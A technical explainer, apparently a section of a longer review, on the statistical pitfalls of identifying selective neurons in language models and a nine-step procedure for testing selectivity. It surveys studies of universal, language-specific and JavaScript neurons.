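They examined 25 coordinates this way, and the average coordinate had 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the top-ten lists for coordinates and 82% of those for random directions, compared with 14% of random sets of sentences. Similar sentences have similar hidden states, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to have something in common.

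### Longer residual vectors

Some researchers look for selective directions in the residual stream instead of selective neurons. A raw projection onto a direction of length 1 is the vector's length times its cosine with the direction, so it scales with the vector's length. In most models, normalisation prevents the vector's length from affecting neurons in this way.

Suppose every token in a text has a cosine of 0.02 with some direction. Ordinary tokens have vectors of length 50, so their projection onto that direction is 1, while the first token has a vector of length 5,000, so its projection is 100. The average projection is 9.3 over 12 tokens and 1.8 over 120. The factor of 100 is modest, since Shi and colleagues describe first-token activations hundreds or even thousands of times larger than those of other tokens. Guda, however, reports that residual vectors vary very little in length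 in the models tested. If that is true of ordinary tokens in general, length matters mainly when a comparison includes spike tokens or involves different layers or models.

The effect can be large across layers. If vectors grow by 4.5% per layer, a projection is about eight times larger after 48 layers, even if their direction stays the same.

Wu and colleagues encountered the problem when comparing Qwen3 models. They added directions for concepts such as Paris to the residual streams and measured how much this favoured related words. In raw units, the effect grew steadily from the model with 0.6 billion parameters to the one with 14 billion. But the added vector was between 12% and 27% of the length of the residual vector, so its relative strength differed between models. After they scaled the added vector in proportion to the residual vector's length and chose the layer and strength on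 separate concepts, there was no significant trend. Units were only part of the cause, since there was also no significant trend in raw units when they used a better measure of the effect.

### Picking the best of 458,752 neurons

Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons. If none of them responded to medical content and we tested each at a significance threshold of 0.001, we would expect about 459 to pass by chance. Correlations between neurons could make the actual number much higher or lower in a given experiment, but they don't change the expected number.

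The neuron that differs most between two sets of texts can look selective by chance. Suppose we compare 20 medical texts with 20 general ones, using each neuron's average activation over each text. If the neurons are independent and their averages are normally distributed, the top neuron will typically differ by about 1.5 standard deviations between the two sets, even if nothing in the model responds to medicine. That is well above 0.8, the usual threshold for a "large" effect.

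Wu and colleagues found this kind of inflation in real neurons. In one model, the neurons that seemed most selective for a concept had a difference of about 6 spreads on the data used to choose them and about 2 on new data. For several concepts, the result on new data was worse than for made-up concepts.

Even an untrained network can produce apparent discoveries. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of a dead salmon's brain scan seemed to show responses to human emotions. The paper ran 300 film-review sentences through a BERT model with random weights and found that several of the main directions of variation in its hidden states correlated with positive or negative sentiment, at a significance threshold of 0.05. It deliberately made no correction for the number of tests, and according to the paper, the correlations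 would probably not survive one.

A separate problem is that a probe on the same random network also predicted sentiment better than chance. A network with random weights still passes on information about which words are in the text, so some of its neurons will have different activations on different kinds of text, even on new data. A repeatable difference therefore doesn't show that the model learned to detect anything.

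Some search methods return neurons almost regardless of the data. LAPE (language activation probability entropy) scores neurons by how concentrated their firing is in a few languages. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) describes the method as selecting the 1% to 5% of neurons with the best scores. One percent of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B is about 4,590. If we replaced the languages with random batches of English text, some neurons would still have the best scores, so the method would probably still return thousands.

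### Tokens from the same document

A significance test usually assumes independent samples, but tokens from one document share a topic, an author and a format. If each document has m tokens, and ρ is the correlation between a neuron's activations on two tokens of the same document, then n tokens are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose we have ten medical documents of 1,000 tokens each and ρ is only 0.05. The 10,000 tokens are worth about 196, and the true standard error is about seven times larger than a simple calculation suggests. A difference that seems to be 5 standard errors is really 0.7.

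This is only a calculation, and ρ will differ between neurons. It is likely to be highest for neurons that follow something constant within a document, such as its language or format. Testing on new tokens doesn't help if they come from the same ten documents. If one document is a long case report about a patient called Margaret, a neuron that detects "Margaret" will look selective for medical text in both halves. Wu and colleagues partly avoided this problem by treating whole sentences rather than tokens as samples.

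### What differences, ratios and firing rates miss

Dividing by the spread or using a ratio removes the advantage of neurons with large activations, but creates other problems. Neuron C in this table is almost always silent:

| Neuron | General average (spread) | Medical average | Difference | Difference in spreads | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 (4) | 11 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.1 |
| B | 0.05 (0.1) | 0.35 | 0.3 | 3 | 7 |
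| C | 0.001 (0.03) | 0.02 | 0.019 | 0.6 | 20 |

A different neuron ranks first on each of the three scores. C ranks first on ratio because its general average is close to zero, and a few extra firings could easily produce its medical average. Suppose a neuron fires on one in 10,000 tokens, whatever the text. In two samples of 10,000 independent tokens each, it has a 47% chance of firing in only one, which makes the ratio zero or infinite. Ratios also don't make sense for gated neurons whose average can be negative.

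The difference measured in spreads is the best of the three scores here, but it can become very large when a neuron's activation is so weak that its spread is nearly zero. It also depends on whether we measure single tokens or whole texts. If we average A's activation over texts of 100 independent tokens, its spread falls from 4 to 0.4 and its difference rises from 0.25 spreads to 2.5, which passes the usual threshold for a large effect.

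LAPE uses firing rates, which don't depend on a neuron's scale. It divides a neuron's rate in each language by the sum of its rates, so that the results r̃_k add up to one, and computes

−Σ_k r̃_k log r̃_k

A low score means the neuron fires mostly in a few languages. Because of the division, LAPE has the same weakness as a ratio. A neuron that fires on 0.01% of French tokens and never in six other languages gets the lowest possible score, 0. One that fires on 90% of French tokens and 10% of tokens in each of the others scores 1.39, not far from the maximum of 1.95. *Language Arithmetics* reports that the method therefore discards weakly active neurons before ranking the rest.

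Firing rates also miss neurons that always fire but at different levels in different languages. If a neuron is always positive but averages 15 on French and 5 on everything else, its firing rate is 100% in every language and it gets the worst possible score. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* found real neurons with positive values in all seven languages but a distinct range for one of them.

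The largest gap between the methods was for English. LAPE found 61 English neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, and mean-patching them raised the loss on English by only 0.004. The overlap method found 188, and patching them raised it by 1.47. About 70% of the 188 had a negative average activation on English, and the paper argues that firing rates miss them because they carry information in their negative values. But SiLU never goes below about −0.28, so these neurons are nearly off on English. Since the 188 neurons averaged 0.69 on the other languages, many of them look more like detectors of non-English text.

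A simple difference in firing rates would probably find these neurons. LAPE doesn't, because it selects neurons whose firing is concentrated in a few languages, and these fire across six. A neuron that fires on 10% of English tokens and 90% of tokens in each of the other six languages scores 1.85, close to the maximum.

Rates seem even less useful for the full activation of a gated neuron, which is the product of its gate and up readings. When the researchers selected neurons by this product instead of the gate value, the average ratio of target-language damage to damage elsewhere fell from 22.8 to 4.5 for LAPE, and from 273.7 to 193.9 for the overlap method. They attribute this to the product being positive about 50% of the time in every layer. That figure is an average over all neurons. Because the sign of a gated neuron is arbitrary, the average would be about 50% even if each neuron's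 product were always positive or always negative.

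## How to test whether a neuron's selectivity is real

A neuron that detects medical text and a neuron that is always strongly active can both have a higher average on medical text than on general text. Nine steps help tell them apart. The examples use the two invented neurons from the previous section. Neuron A averages 10 on general text and 11 on medical text, with a spread of 4. Neuron B averages 0.05 on general text and 0.35 on medical text, with a spread of 0.1.

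### 1. Fix the site and the tokens

A gated neuron's selectivity can be measured from its gate value or its full activation. The full activation is the better default because the layer multiplies it by the output weights. The choice also affects patching. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* selected neurons by their full activations, then patched either the gate value or the full activation. The ratio of target-language damage to other damage was 194 for the gate value and 97 for the full activation. One reason is that a typical neuron's averages for different languages were about four times closer together in the full activation, so patching changed the full activation less.

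The sign of a gated neuron's activation is arbitrary, so one should decide which sign counts as a response before comparing the texts. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), which studies protein language models, reverses the score of any neuron whose activations are mostly negative. Multiplying the activations by −1 has the same effect.

The next step is to choose which tokens to average over. The averages should exclude the beginning-of-text marker, the first few tokens and the delimiters, unless both sets of texts contain the same share of each. They should cover the same positions in every text, such as tokens 11 to 110, so that position affects both averages equally. Any chat template should also be the same for both sets.

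### 2. Measure the baseline

Run the model on a broad sample of reference text and record three numbers for each neuron:

μ = average activation

σ = standard deviation of the activation

r = share of tokens with an activation above a threshold t

We can use these numbers to see what value is ordinary for each neuron. An activation of 14 is only one standard deviation above average for neuron A, while 0.35 is three standard deviations above average for neuron B.

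The firing rate r is hard to interpret without its threshold. If the activations are normally distributed, a threshold of 0 makes neuron A fire on 99% of general tokens and neuron B on 69%. With a threshold of 0.2, B fires on 7% of general tokens and 93% of medical ones, while A still fires on over 99% of both.

The reference sample should cover many kinds of writing. A hundred thousand tokens of Wikipedia are plenty for estimating an average, but they contain no dialogue, code or forum posts, so a neuron that responds to encyclopaedic prose can look as if it is always on.

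### 3. Use scores that don't depend on scale

The standardised difference, or Cohen's d, divides the difference between the averages by the pooled standard deviation s:

d = (ā_M − ā_G)/s

s² = [(n_M − 1)s_M² + (n_G − 1)s_G²]/(n_M + n_G − 2)

M stands for medical text, G for general text and n for the number of samples.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random medical token has a higher activation than a random general one, with ties counting as half:

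AUROC = P(a_M > a_G) + ½P(a_M = a_G)

It is 0.5 for a neuron whose activation gives no information about the type of text, and 1 for one that separates the two types perfectly.

The overlap is the area that the two distributions share:

overlap = ∫ min(f_M(v), f_G(v)) dv

Here f_M(v) and f_G(v) are the densities of the activation value v on each kind of text. An overlap of 1 means the distributions are identical.

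Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derived a formula that links the first two scores when both distributions are normal: AUROC = Φ(d/√2). If the spreads are also equal, the overlap is 2Φ(−|d|/2). For the two neurons, this gives:

| Score | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised difference | 0.25 | 3 |
| AUROC | 0.57 | 0.98 |
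| Overlap | 0.90 | 0.13 |

A guess based on neuron A's activation would be only slightly better than a coin toss. In simulations, Austin and Steyerberg found that their formula for the AUROC became less accurate as the data became more skewed. Real activations are often very skewed, so comparing the actual values is a safer way to compute the AUROC.

Multiplying all of a neuron's activations by 10 doesn't change the overlap, the AUROC or Cohen's d. *Measuring Distribution Similarities Between Samples* notes that the overlap also stays the same under any smooth, strictly increasing transformation. The AUROC does too, because it depends only on the order of the values. Cohen's d can change under such a transformation, for instance when a model squares its positive activations.

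Comparing the scores can also reveal selectivity that some of them miss. Suppose a gated neuron averages zero on both general and medical text, but its standard deviation is 1 on general text and 5 on medical text. Then d is 0 and the AUROC is 0.5, but the overlap is only 0.35. The neuron responds strongly to medical text, with positive values on some tokens and negative values on others.

Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026), in *Not normal*, compared such scores on simulated data with different means, spreads and skewness. Overlap calculated from d was biased when one group's spread was five times the other's. Overlap estimated from the full distributions worked well for unequal spreads but was less reliable when the two groups really were the same.

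Small samples make that last problem worse. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* estimates each distribution with a histogram of 400 bins, covering three standard deviations on either side of the neuron's average. This works with 100,000 tokens per language, but with only 100, most bins would be empty and two samples from the same distribution would seem to have little in common.

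None of the three scores works well for a neuron that fires rarely. Suppose a neuron fires on 5% of medical tokens and 0.5% of general ones, always at the same strength. Its AUROC is only 0.52 because it doesn't fire on most tokens of either kind. But if the medical and general samples are the same size, 91% of its firings are on medical tokens. For such neurons, the share of firings that occur on the target text is a better score.

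### 4. Build control texts

B's scores show that it separates these medical texts from these general ones, but the texts may differ in more than topic. For instance, medical papers are more formal than most writing and contain more rare words.

Control texts should match the medical texts in length, format, language and word frequency but have a different topic, such as law or engineering. It also helps to add casual medical texts, such as posts from a patients' forum. Suppose B's averages on the four kinds of text are:

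| | Medical | Not medical |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Casual | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The original comparison, of formal medical text with casual general text, gave a Cohen's d of 3. Comparing formal medical text with formal text on other topics gives a d of 0.2 and an AUROC of 0.56. Neuron B detects formal writing, and its activation barely depends on whether the text is medical.

*PSF-Med* (2026) describes an example from a medical model that answers questions about images. The unit is a feature, number 3818, rather than a neuron. Its activation was between 280 and 386 when the question was formal, as in "Is there radiographic evidence of cardiomegaly?", and below 50 when it was casual, as in "Does this show a big heart?" Casual questions containing the word "evidence" could still give low activations, and formal questions without it gave high ones, so the word was not the cause.

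A selectivity test has to compare a neuron's activations on the target and control texts directly. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, warn against concluding that two effects differ because one is statistically significant and the other isn't. If neuron B's activation differs significantly between medical and general text but not between legal and general text, the neuron may still respond almost equally to medical and legal text.

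Text length alone can reverse a result. In *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts*, Nadolskis, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2026) predicted people's brain activity while they looked at pictures, using a text description of each picture and features from a vision model. In brain regions that respond to places, the vision features improved the prediction more when the text was a 10-word caption than when it was a 41-word narrative. When the text was four captions, about 42 words in total, the vision features improved the prediction less than with the narrative.

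Scrambled texts are another control. Nadolskis and colleagues replaced the nouns, names, verbs, adjectives and numbers in each description with other words from the same collection of descriptions, mostly of the same part of speech. They kept the length and the function words (such as "the" and "of"). They also took texts apart and reassembled them unchanged, to check that this process didn't affect the results. To test a medical neuron, the replacements would have to come from non-medical text, or the scrambled text would still be full of medical words. If the neuron still responds to the scrambled text, it is probably responding to sentence structure, punctuation or function words.

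A second kind of scrambling keeps the words and shuffles their order. A neuron that responds just as strongly to the shuffled text is responding to individual words. That may be enough to call it a medical-word neuron, but not to show that it responds to what the sentences mean.

The right control depends on the concept. To test a neuron for French, one can use translations of the same sentences, so that the texts differ in language but not in meaning. Wu and colleagues did this for Chinese and English. To test neurons that seemed to respond to numbers, they compared digits with spelled-out words, such as "17" and "seventeen".

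Researchers can also search for counterexamples. Ma and colleagues had a language model write text that contained no reasoning but was meant to activate a supposed reasoning latent. They also had it paraphrase the reasoning texts that activated the latent most, to try to remove the activation while keeping the meaning. The same method would work for a medical neuron.

### 5. Shuffle the labels by document

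A permutation test shows how large a score can get by chance. Randomly reassign the labels "medical" and "general", recompute the score, and repeat this R times. If k of the shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

p = (1 + k)/(R + 1)

When the test shuffles labels, all the tokens in a document must keep the same label. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* calls this whole-block exchangeability, because the test swaps entire blocks of related observations. *Multi-level block permutation* reports that shuffling in blocks controls false positives even when observations depend strongly on each other, though it makes real effects somewhat harder to detect. If each medical document has its own matched control, the test should swap labels only within each pair.

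Treating tokens as independent samples can produce false positives even under a strict significance threshold. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) tested 98,304 neurons for differences between original and AI-written prose, and required a p-value below about 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to a difference of about 5.7 standard errors. In the earlier example with ten long documents, treating tokens as independent made the standard error about seven times too small. With the same underestimate, a neuron could pass the 10⁻⁸ threshold when the difference is only about 0.8 correctly computed standard errors.

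Testing more neurons also requires a stricter threshold. To keep the chance of any false positive below 5% among the 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, the simplest correction (Bonferroni) divides 0.05 by the number of neurons, which gives a threshold of about 1 in 9.2 million. With 12 documents of each kind, there are only about 2.7 million ways to assign the labels, so no neuron could pass, however selective it was. Using 13 of each kind raises this to about 10.4 million, which is just enough.

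A more practical method is to record the highest score of any neuron in each shuffle. If a neuron's real score is higher than 95% of those maxima, it is significant after correcting for all the neurons tested. A thousand shuffles are enough, and the method also accounts for correlations between neurons. It needs a score that doesn't depend on scale, because otherwise nearly all the maxima would come from neurons like A, and B could not pass the test.

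### 6. Select on one half and score on the other

A permutation test can show that the best neuron is better than chance, but picking the neuron for its high score still inflates that score. Makin and Orban de Xivry call this circular analysis. The simplest solution is to select neurons on one half of the data and report their scores on the other half. The two scores can differ a lot, as in Wu and colleagues' drop from about 6 spreads to about 2.

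Researchers should make all choices, including the layer, the sign, the firing threshold and the score, using only the first half of the data. Picking whichever sign works better on the second half would give even a useless neuron an AUROC slightly above 0.5.

The text used to select neurons and the text used to score them should come from different documents, and preferably from different sources. For example, one could select neurons on textbooks and score them on case reports. If a neuron responds to one publisher's reference style, its score should then fall.

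Splitting the data also makes the correction for multiple tests much milder. If the first half yields ten candidates, the second half needs only ten tests, and the threshold for each is 0.005 instead of about 1 in 9.2 million.

### 7. Compare with neurons of similar scale

Even a high score on new documents may not be unusual, because medical and general texts differ in many ways and a large share of the neurons in a layer may reflect those differences to some extent.

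One way to check a candidate neuron, B, is to compare its AUROC on the second half of the texts with that of the 100 neurons in the same layer whose mean, spread and firing rate on the reference text are closest to B's. If B scores 0.98 and none of the others exceeds 0.7, B stands out. If thirty of them exceed 0.9, the texts probably differ in some way that affects the whole layer.

*Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) shows why it matters to compare top-ranked neurons with random ones. It used neurons to detect when a language model makes up medical information. In one condition, detectors built from the highest-ranked neurons had an AUROC of 0.808, compared with 0.807 for detectors built from the same number of random neurons. Across four such comparisons, the gap was never more than 0.007. The information was available almost everywhere, so the ranking had not found special neurons.

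*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a copy of the model with random weights as a control. Other options are to randomise only one block of layers or use an earlier training checkpoint. If the best neuron in the random copy scores 0.9, a score of 0.92 in the trained model is weak evidence that training produced a detector.

### 8. Remove the direction of the mean vector

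Subtracting the mean vector m from every token's input to remove its influence doesn't change a plain neuron's three scores if they are computed from pre-activations. The subtraction lowers every pre-activation by the same amount, w·m, so the order of the values and the distances between them stay the same.

A more useful test is to remove everything that lies along the direction of m. Let u = m/‖m‖, with m measured on the reference text. Then compute the neuron's activation from

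x′ = x − (u·x)u

This matters because some texts may contain more of the shared component than others. With a bar for the average over each kind of text, the difference between the average pre-activations is

w·(x̄_M − x̄_G) = (w·u)(u·(x̄_M − x̄_G)) + w·(x̄′_M − x̄′_G)

The first term comes from the amount of the shared component, and the second from everything else.

Suppose that w·u is 0.5 for neuron A, and that the component along u averages 20 on general text and 22 on medical text. That component then contributes 0.5 × (22 − 20) = 1.0, which is A's entire difference between the two kinds of text. Once the component is removed, A has the same average on both. If B's weights are perpendicular to u, its difference of 0.3 doesn't change.

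Testing a gated neuron requires computing both the gate and up readings from x′ before multiplying them. The result is harder to interpret because the mean vector can amplify the neuron's response. If it adds a constant 4 to the gate reading, differences in the up reading become about four times larger in the output. Removing the mean direction could then eliminate a real response that the model uses, so failing this step casts doubt on the neuron's selectivity but doesn't disprove it.

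Single outlier coordinates should be checked the same way, by replacing each one in x with its average and recomputing the scores. A large drop means that the neuron's activation mostly depended on that coordinate.

### 9. Patch the neuron and compare the damage

The last step tests whether the model uses the neuron's response. Mean-patch the neuron, rather than zeroing it, using its average on general text. Then measure how much the model's loss rises on medical text (ΔL_M) and on other text (ΔL_O). Two useful measures are

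ΔL_M/ΔL_O and ΔL_M − ΔL_O

The ratio is easy to compare between studies but becomes unstable when the loss on other text barely rises. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports a ratio of 203 for one comparison, in which the loss rose by 0.265 on the target languages and by 0.001 on the others. Because the 0.001 is rounded, the ratio could be anywhere from about 177 to 530. The difference between the two increases, 0.264, is much more stable.

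Patching one neuron out of hundreds of thousands may have no measurable effect, so researchers usually take all the neurons that passed the earlier steps and patch them together. They then need to compare the damage with the damage from patching control neurons, because patching moves B by three spreads on medical text, and moving any neuron that far might do some damage.

The same paper tested this by shifting random neurons in the same layers by as many standard deviations as the selected ones, between 1.6 and 2.2. Shifting the selected neurons raised the loss by 1.198 on the target languages and 0.006 on the others, while shifting the random ones raised it by 0.013 on both. This is strong evidence that the size of the shift doesn't explain the increase in loss. The evidence would be stronger if the controls matched the length of each neuron's output weights, which determines how far a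 given shift moves the residual stream.

A selectivity test needs more than one set of random neurons as controls. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) used five random edits to the same layers as controls for edits meant to stop a model from repeating itself. For one model, four of the five random edits produced no more loops than the selected edit. With only five controls, the p-value could not have been lower than 1/6 even if the selected edit had beaten all of them.

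It also helps to measure how many randomly chosen neurons must be removed to do equal damage. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) did this for a set of neurons whose removal made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fail four benchmarks completely. Removing random neurons had a comparable effect only when the number removed approached 10% of all neurons. This shows that the chosen neurons are important, but not that they are selective, because all four benchmarks collapsed.

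### What each pattern of results means

| Pattern | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Large raw difference, AUROC near 0.5 | The neuron has a large scale, like A |
| High AUROC against general text, near 0.5 against matched controls | It responds to length, format or style, as B does in the example |
| High AUROC even after replacing the medical words | It responds to sentence structure, punctuation or function words |
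| Equally strong response when the words are out of order | It responds to individual words |
| Significant when shuffling tokens, not when shuffling documents | A few documents produce the effect, or there are too few documents to tell |
| High score on the first half, near chance on the second | It was selected by luck or responds to something specific to the first half |
| High score, but similar neurons score just as high | The texts differ in a way that affects much of the layer |
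| Score disappears without the mean direction | It follows the shared component, or uses it as an amplifier |
| Passes every earlier step, but patching does no damage | It is selective, but the model doesn't need it for these predictions |
| Patching damages medical and other text equally | The model uses it for general purposes, whether or not it responds more to medical text |
| Passes every step | It responds to medical content, and the model uses that response |

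Which steps a neuron fails matters more than how many. A neuron that fails only the patching step may still be an excellent detector, but one that fails the comparison with matched controls is not a medical detector, even if it passes every other step.

### What the test can miss

Standardising inflates the scores of nearly silent neurons, so the test needs a minimum level of activity. The filter in *Language Arithmetics* requires a neuron to exceed the 95th percentile of all activations in at least one language. But a threshold on raw activations could also exclude B, whose activations never get close to A's usual values. A threshold on σ‖v‖, the neuron's spread times the length of its output weight vector v, would be better because this product measures how much the neuron's variation changes the residual stream.

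Magnitude can also carry information that no single neuron shows clearly. A has an AUROC of only 0.57, but the average of 100 independent neurons like A would have an AUROC of 0.96, and a later layer could easily compute that average. A neuron like A that fails the test is therefore not a medical detector by itself, but it may still help detect medicine.

Matching can remove the concept along with the confound. Medical text contains rare technical words, so a control text matched for word frequency and style may have to be about a related subject, such as veterinary science. A neuron that is selective for medicine might then fail the test. Matching one property can also change another. When Nadolskis and colleagues joined four captions to match the length of a narrative, the text became more repetitive and came from several writers instead of one. They also found that scrambling made their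 predictions much less accurate overall, so they don't treat it as a clean way to separate form from content.

A neuron can be selective without affecting the model's output. Its output weights may be tiny, or later layers may not use its signal. Other parts of the network may also compensate when it is removed, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes as a common reason why removing a component changes nothing. Patching several candidates at once can reveal such backups, but only if they are among the candidates.

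## What reported selective neurons look like under stricter controls

Researchers have applied some of these tests to real neurons, but rarely all of them to the same neuron. A small group of neurons passes convincingly. Other findings, such as how many neurons a model has for English or whether its number neurons respond most strongly to a particular number, depend heavily on how the researchers selected the neurons.

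### Neurons that recur across training runs

Researchers can find neurons that may be selective without first choosing a concept, by comparing models trained from different random weights. If two models each have a neuron that fires on the same tokens, that neuron is unlikely to be an accident of training. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for such neurons in five copies of GPT-2 medium that differed only in their random seed.

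"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" compares neurons across five copies of the same model trained from different random seeds. For each neuron in the first copy, it finds the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four over 100 million tokens, then averages the four correlations. It subtracts a baseline, computed the same way after replacing each layer's neurons with random mixtures of them, to get the neuron's excess correlation. The paper calls a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, though it acknowledges that no threshold is principled. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) qualified. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 small.

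A high baseline doesn't help a neuron pass this test, because correlation subtracts each neuron's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Universal neurons tend to have low baselines. They have large negative biases, fire rarely and occasionally reach very high values, as one would expect of neurons that detect something uncommon. The pre-activations of the other neurons usually look normally distributed, so a model with a constant offset plus normal variation describes most GPT-2 neurons well, but not the universal ones.

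To find out what the universal neurons respond to, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each one labels every token (for example, by whether it contains a digit) and measures how much of a neuron's variance the label explains:

1 − [(1 − β)σ₀² + βσ₁²]/σ²

Here β is the share of tokens that have the label, σ₁² and σ₀² are the variances of the activation on tokens with and without the label, and σ² is its overall variance. Like the standardised difference, this score doesn't depend on the activation's scale. If half the tokens are medical, the label "medical" explains 1.5% of the variance of the invented neuron A and 69% of neuron B's.

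The most common universal neurons fire on one particular word or piece of a word. Others respond to a letter of the alphabet, negation, a comma in the previous token, or places in Canada. One fires in medical text such as PubMed abstracts but not in the rest of the dataset. Since the dataset also contains court opinions, patents and scientific preprints, this neuron probably does more than detect formal prose. Testing it on abstracts from other fields would be a stricter control.

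A neuron that recurs across models doesn't necessarily respond to content. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 60 on the first of every 500 tokens and otherwise vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is about 0.88, even though they share only a response to position. Some of the universal neurons do respond only to position.

These neurons also seem to persist through training. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) compared five GPT-2 small models after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps. Universal neurons were highly stable between checkpoints, especially in deeper layers, and removing them significantly affected the models' predictions.

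### Shared neurons in larger models

The models in those studies were small, and the copies shared an architecture and training data. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, compared models from different families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5) with up to 30 billion parameters. They matched two neurons if each was the other's most correlated neuron in the opposite model. This rule sets no minimum correlation, but untrained models produced few matches and no trend with size, so chance alone doesn't explain the results.

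The number of shared neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so their share falls to 40% of what it was. Most neurons in a large model therefore have no clear counterpart in another model.

The shared neurons also became more selective as model size increased. Dravid and colleagues compared each neuron's output weights with the output vector of every vocabulary token and computed the excess kurtosis of the similarities. A high value means the neuron affects a few tokens much more than the rest. The average rose with model size for shared neurons and stayed near zero for the others. The kurtosis of the pre-activations, which depends on the input text rather than the output weights, showed the same pattern.

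Part of this trend could come from the matching procedure. If it tends to pick the most selective neurons, and picks a smaller share of all neurons in larger models, the average selectivity of the chosen neurons will rise with model size even if the overall distribution stays the same, just as the top 4% of a class has a higher average mark than the top 10%. The chosen neurons would be no less selective, but the claim that increasing model size makes neurons more selective would be weaker.

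The strongest evidence comes from one neuron in Pythia-6.9B that fires on JavaScript. Dravid and colleagues found it using general text and code, then tested it on a separate collection of functions in several programming languages. They selected the functions with the highest activations until they had as many tokens as the collection's JavaScript functions, then compared the two sets using F1, which is 1 when they match exactly. They then trained GPT-2 further on the selected functions.

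| How they chose the functions | F1 | Perplexity on new JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| A JavaScript neuron without a match in the other model | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| The shared JavaScript neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| True labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

This is close to an ideal test of selectivity, because the data is new and the control texts are also code. The neuron in the second row also activated on JavaScript in the original dataset, but on the new collection it fired on web programming in general and was barely better than chance at detecting JavaScript. Bolukbasi and colleagues found a BERT unit that seemed to mean something different in each of their datasets. That unit was a residual coordinate, and the failed JavaScript detector shows that neurons can mislead in the same way. One pair of neurons doesn't show how often shared neurons pass such a test or how often others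 fail it.

### Language neurons and firing rates

Most work on language neurons builds on *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024), which introduced LAPE, the entropy of a neuron's firing rates across languages. They measured each neuron's firing rate on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language and kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. A neuron also had to fire on a minimum share of tokens in at least one language, which was 51.5% for Llama 2 70B.

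That minimum removes many real detectors along with the nearly silent neurons. A neuron that fires only on the French word "de" would never reach 51.5%, however reliable it was, so LAPE finds neurons that are active throughout a language rather than on particular words. The method also depends heavily on its thresholds, according to *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025).

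Tang and colleagues then zeroed the neurons for one language at a time. In Llama 2 7B, this mainly raised perplexity on that language. When they replaced firing rates with average activations in the same formula, zeroing one language's neurons also affected other languages. For example, zeroing the "Indonesian" neurons also hurt performance in Spanish. Average activations can be negative, which makes an entropy computed from them hard to interpret, so this may not be a fair test of activation size.

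GPT-4 rated Llama 2 70B's answers from 1 to 10. Zeroing the Chinese neurons lowered the score for Chinese from 4.30 to 2.46, while zeroing random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. The separation between related languages was much weaker. Zeroing the Spanish neurons lowered the score for French by 1.62 points and the score for Spanish by 1.50, so it would be hard to call those neurons specific to Spanish.

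The Chinese neurons aren't specific to Chinese either. About a quarter of the neurons for Chinese and Japanese were the same, which Tang and colleagues attribute to shared characters. In their example answer with the Chinese neurons zeroed, the model still wrote a good deal of Chinese, but in traditional instead of simplified characters and mixed with English. At least some of these neurons may therefore respond to the writing system more than the language, which fits the thesis of *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026).

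LAPE identified only 836 neurons for English in the 70B model, compared with about 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other six languages. Much of this difference comes from the measure itself, although Tang and colleagues suggest that English needs fewer neurons because it dominates the training data.

### Comparing whole distributions

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* replaces firing rates with the overlap between a neuron's activation distributions in different languages. For each neuron, the method splits the seven languages into two groups to minimize the largest overlap between any two languages in different groups. If that overlap is below a threshold, about 0.40 in Llama 3.1 8B, the method selects the neuron and assigns it to the smaller group. For example, it assigns a neuron to French if French overlaps by at most 0.2 with every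 other language and the others overlap heavily with each other. The smaller group can also contain two or three languages.

The paper reports that mean-patching these neurons did 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to the target language as mean-patching LAPE's, measured on Wikipedia text. The next table gives the rise in loss on the target language after zeroing and after mean-patching:

| Language | Neurons, LAPE | Neurons, overlap | Zeroing, LAPE | Zeroing, overlap | Mean-patching, LAPE | Mean-patching, overlap |
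|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 715 | 27 | 0.280 | 0.006 | 0.332 | 0.009 |
| English | 61 | 188 | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.004 | 1.466 |
| French | 822 | 780 | 0.121 | 0.297 | 0.141 | 1.208 |
| Indonesian | 1,057 | 915 | 0.239 | 0.419 | 0.336 | 0.605 |
| Japanese | 871 | 247 | 1.724 | 0.834 | 2.169 | 1.596 |
| Spanish | 619 | 616 | 0.066 | 0.165 | 0.075 | 1.843 |
| Vietnamese | 442 | 199 | 0.406 | 0.881 | 0.918 | 1.662 |

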